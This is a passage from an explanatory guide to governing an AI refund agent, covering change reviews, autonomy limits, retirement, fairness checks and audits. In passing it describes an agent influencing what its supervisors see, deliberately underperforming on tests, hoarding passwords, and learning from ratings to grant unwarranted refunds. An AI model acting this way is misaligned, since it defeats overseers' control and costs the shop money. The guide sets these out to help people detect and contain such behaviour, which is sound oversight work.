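| The agent correctly applies the policy, but the result is unreasonable, such as refusing a late claim when the parcel itself was late | The mandate or the returns policy |
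| The agent pays twice when a confirmation is slow | The controls, so that the payment system rejects the second payment |
| Approvers keep accepting photographs of the wrong product | The approvers' training, screen or workload |
| The agent refunds a whole set when one cup is broken | The agent's instructions or model |

Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions takes five minutes, but after a year of such additions the instructions may contradict each other. The World Economic Forum recommends an improvement plan that specifies each change, the reason for it and how the team will check it. A person should review every update before it takes effect.

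After changing an agent, the designers test whether the change works and whether it has broken anything else. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes software that rewrites an agent's instructions without access to some of the old tests. The designers then measure what share of these hidden tests the new version still passes. Passing the other tests would prove less, because the software could have adjusted the instructions until the agent passed them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking any model update that fails a minimum standard until someone has reviewed it.

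The new version should again handle only a small share of requests at first, with the old one ready to take over. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes how a deployed system repairs its tools. A monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches and flags faulty tools. A repaired tool goes live only after it passes a separate set of tests and a person reviews it, and the operators can restore the old version by changing a setting.

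Finally, the owner tells the people who reported the problem what she did about it. An approver who reports the broken cups three times and hears nothing probably won't report them again.

### Which changes need a review

A change review is the check that a changed agent must pass before it goes back into use. IMDA lists four kinds of trigger for this review.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | In the shop |
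|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates and modified tools | The supplier replaces the model |
| Environmental | A shift in subject matter or business context | The shop starts selling furniture |
| Performance | Unusual or worse behaviour | Appeals double in a month |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A law extends the right to return goods |

IMDA also suggests grading changes by risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, can get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy, may need a full review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately.

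The grades are sensible, but the example of prompts could mislead people, because even a small edit such as changing "may refund" to "should refund" could affect hundreds of payments a day. The shop could instead grade an edit by its effect on the test claims, and give it a full review if it changes clearly more outcomes than chance would. It should also test several months of minor edits together, because edits that are harmless individually can add up to a large change in how the agent behaves.

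### Raising and lowering autonomy

The World Economic Forum wants agents to earn more autonomy through evidence from live operation. That evidence has to cover the work the agent would take over. If the owner wants to raise the $100 limit to $150, a perfect record with $40 kettles is weak evidence of how the agent would handle $140 coffee machines. She could have employees work out 300 claims between $100 and $150 without seeing the agent's answers. If the agent's answers matched the employees' on all 300, the rule of three would support an error rate below about 1% in that range.

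A lack of complaints and a new model's better benchmark scores are weaker evidence for giving a refund agent more autonomy. Customers may be quiet because the agent overpays them, and the benchmarks don't measure how well the new model handles refunds. The Forum ties test results to a specific configuration, so a good record with one model doesn't justify more autonomy for the next.

Reducing autonomy should need much less proof. The mandate could require the agent to go back to drafting refunds for employees if:

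- it exceeds its limits, even once;
- the audit sample shows more errors than the owner accepted at release;
- the model or a tool changes without notice;
- the logs have gaps, or the agent no longer has an owner.

If the problem affects only glassware, the shop can restrict the agent's work on glassware and leave the rest alone.

The Forum also lists more alarming signs, such as an agent collecting unusual amounts of data or passwords, trying to influence what its supervisors see, or deliberately doing badly in tests. It wants organisations to contain such an agent immediately and investigate.

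### When to retire an agent

Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, a guide to managing agents, recommends deciding whether to retire an agent based on how much people use it and what it is worth. That value should take into account the work the agent creates. On the estimates so far, the refund agent takes up about 23 hours of employees' time a day: 12 for approvals, five for alerts, nearly three for appeals and just over three for the requests it passes on. Handling all 2,000 requests by hand would take about 167 hours, so the agent saves about 144. The shop still has to subtract the cost of the model, the designers and the wrong refunds from the value of that time.

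The owner should retire the agent if it costs more than it saves, if a serious fault keeps returning, or if the supplier withdraws the model and no replacement passes the tests. She should also retire it if ordinary software can now do the job, for example, if the shop finds after a year that most claims fit twenty fixed rules. The Forum warns of gaps in supervision during the handover, so monitors should stay on duty until the agent's last automatic process has stopped.

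### Checking whether the agent treats customers alike

Before release, testers checked the rule "same evidence, same refund" with rewritten claims. The owner can use live data to see whether the agent still follows it. Suppose that in a random sample of last month's requests, the agent granted 92% of 1,000 in English and 84% of 200 in other languages. The gap is 8 points, and its 95% confidence interval is

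(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = 0.08 ± 0.054

or about 3 to 13 points. Zero is outside this range, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the owner should open an inquiry.

The figures don't yet prove that the agent is unfair, because the two groups may have sent different evidence. This invented breakdown produces exactly the same totals:

| Evidence | Granted in English | Granted in other languages |
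|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 720 of 750 (96%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| No clear photograph | 200 of 250 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| All requests | 920 of 1,000 (92%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

Here, the agent grants the same share of requests in both groups when the evidence is the same. The gap arises because three-quarters of the English speakers sent a clear photograph, compared with a quarter of the others. The shop may still be at fault, for example if the agent asks for photographs only in English. The shop would then need to translate that request without changing the refund rule.

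If the gap remained among customers with similar evidence, the case that the agent was unfair would be much stronger. Designers could then repeat the pre-release test with translated claims. Employees should also decide some claims from each group themselves, because the agent might be judging claims in other languages correctly and paying too many bad claims in English.

Equal rates wouldn't prove fairness either, since one group may have had stronger claims. With only 200 requests in other languages, the owner could easily miss a true gap of three points. If she compares 20 pairs of groups every month, on average one will show a gap by chance. She should choose the comparisons in advance and check any surprise against new data.

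### How feedback can make an agent worse

An agent that learns from customers' ratings may learn to get high ratings by granting requests it should refuse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a service agent that kept a memory of its earlier cases. Between rounds 50 and 60 of an experiment, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating, and that one case was enough for it to associate refunds with high ratings afterwards. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests for this kind of decline over three rounds. It stores each of the agent's answers in memory, along with biased feedback from simulated users, so that an early mistake can influence later answers.

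If satisfaction rises while the share of correct refunds falls, the agent is probably giving money away.

Complaints can push an agent in the same direction. Suppose it underpays 20 customers a day and overpays another 20. If a quarter of the underpaid customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, the owner receives five complaints a day, all about underpayment. She loosens the rules, and the agent then underpays 10 customers a day and overpays 30. Complaints fall by half, but the agent still gets 40 refunds a day wrong. Customers who struggle with English may also complain less often, so the owner might never learn of the 8-point gap from complaints alone.

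If designers treat approved refunds as correct examples for the agent to learn from, the agent learns to repeat its own mistakes whenever approvers are careless. The careless approvers in the earlier example missed 29 of 36 wrong proposals a day, so about 8% of the approved refunds would be wrong. As the agent learned from these refunds, it would agree with the approvers more often, which would look like progress. The agent should learn only from refunds that employees worked out without seeing its answer.

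### How Singapore revised its own guidelines

An organisation has to revise its guidelines as well as its agents. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and released version 1.5 four months later, after comments from more than 60 companies, with a one-page table of the main changes. The new version added recommendations on change reviews, advice to monitor override rates and response times, and more risk factors, including a system's complexity and the use of outside suppliers. An organisation that relied only on the first version could have missed these additions.

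The table is worth imitating because readers can see within minutes which of their own rules to check. But it doesn't show which comments IMDA rejected, or why. It also mentions feedback only from companies, which may care more about workable rules than strict ones. When the shop revises its guidelines, it should record rejected suggestions too, and ask customers and employees for feedback as well as managers. It then has to update the existing mandates and controls, because changing the guidelines doesn't by itself change what any agent can do.

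### What an internal auditor should ask to see

An auditor could start with Microsoft's list of common failures, which includes having no reliable register of agents, reviewing agents only before launch, and combining logs only after an incident. Microsoft also warns of "governance theater", meaning procedures that add work without making anything safer.

An auditor who reads only what the team has prepared will see the procedures at their best. She should choose her own cases, starting from independent records such as the bank's.

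| What to ask for | What should worry her |
|---|---|
| A list of every agent with access to the shop's systems, compared with the register | An unregistered agent, or an owner who has left |
| Ten refunds from the bank's records, with the mandate and model version in force at the time | Nobody knows which version made the payment |
| One change chosen at random, with its trigger, grade, tests and approval | The tests took place after the release |
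| The evidence for the last increase in autonomy | It consists of low complaint and override rates |
| One reported fault, from the first report to the reply | The trail ends at "forwarded to the team" |
| The latest comparison between groups of customers | A gap that nobody investigated |
| The latest results from planted errors | The approvers failed, but the shop still counts their approval as a protection |
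| The access records of a retired agent | One of its passwords still works |
| A change that the review stopped | There has never been one |

If a review has never stopped a change, the proposals may all have been good. To find out, the auditor can take the three riskiest changes of the past year and ask the owner what test result would have led her to refuse each one.
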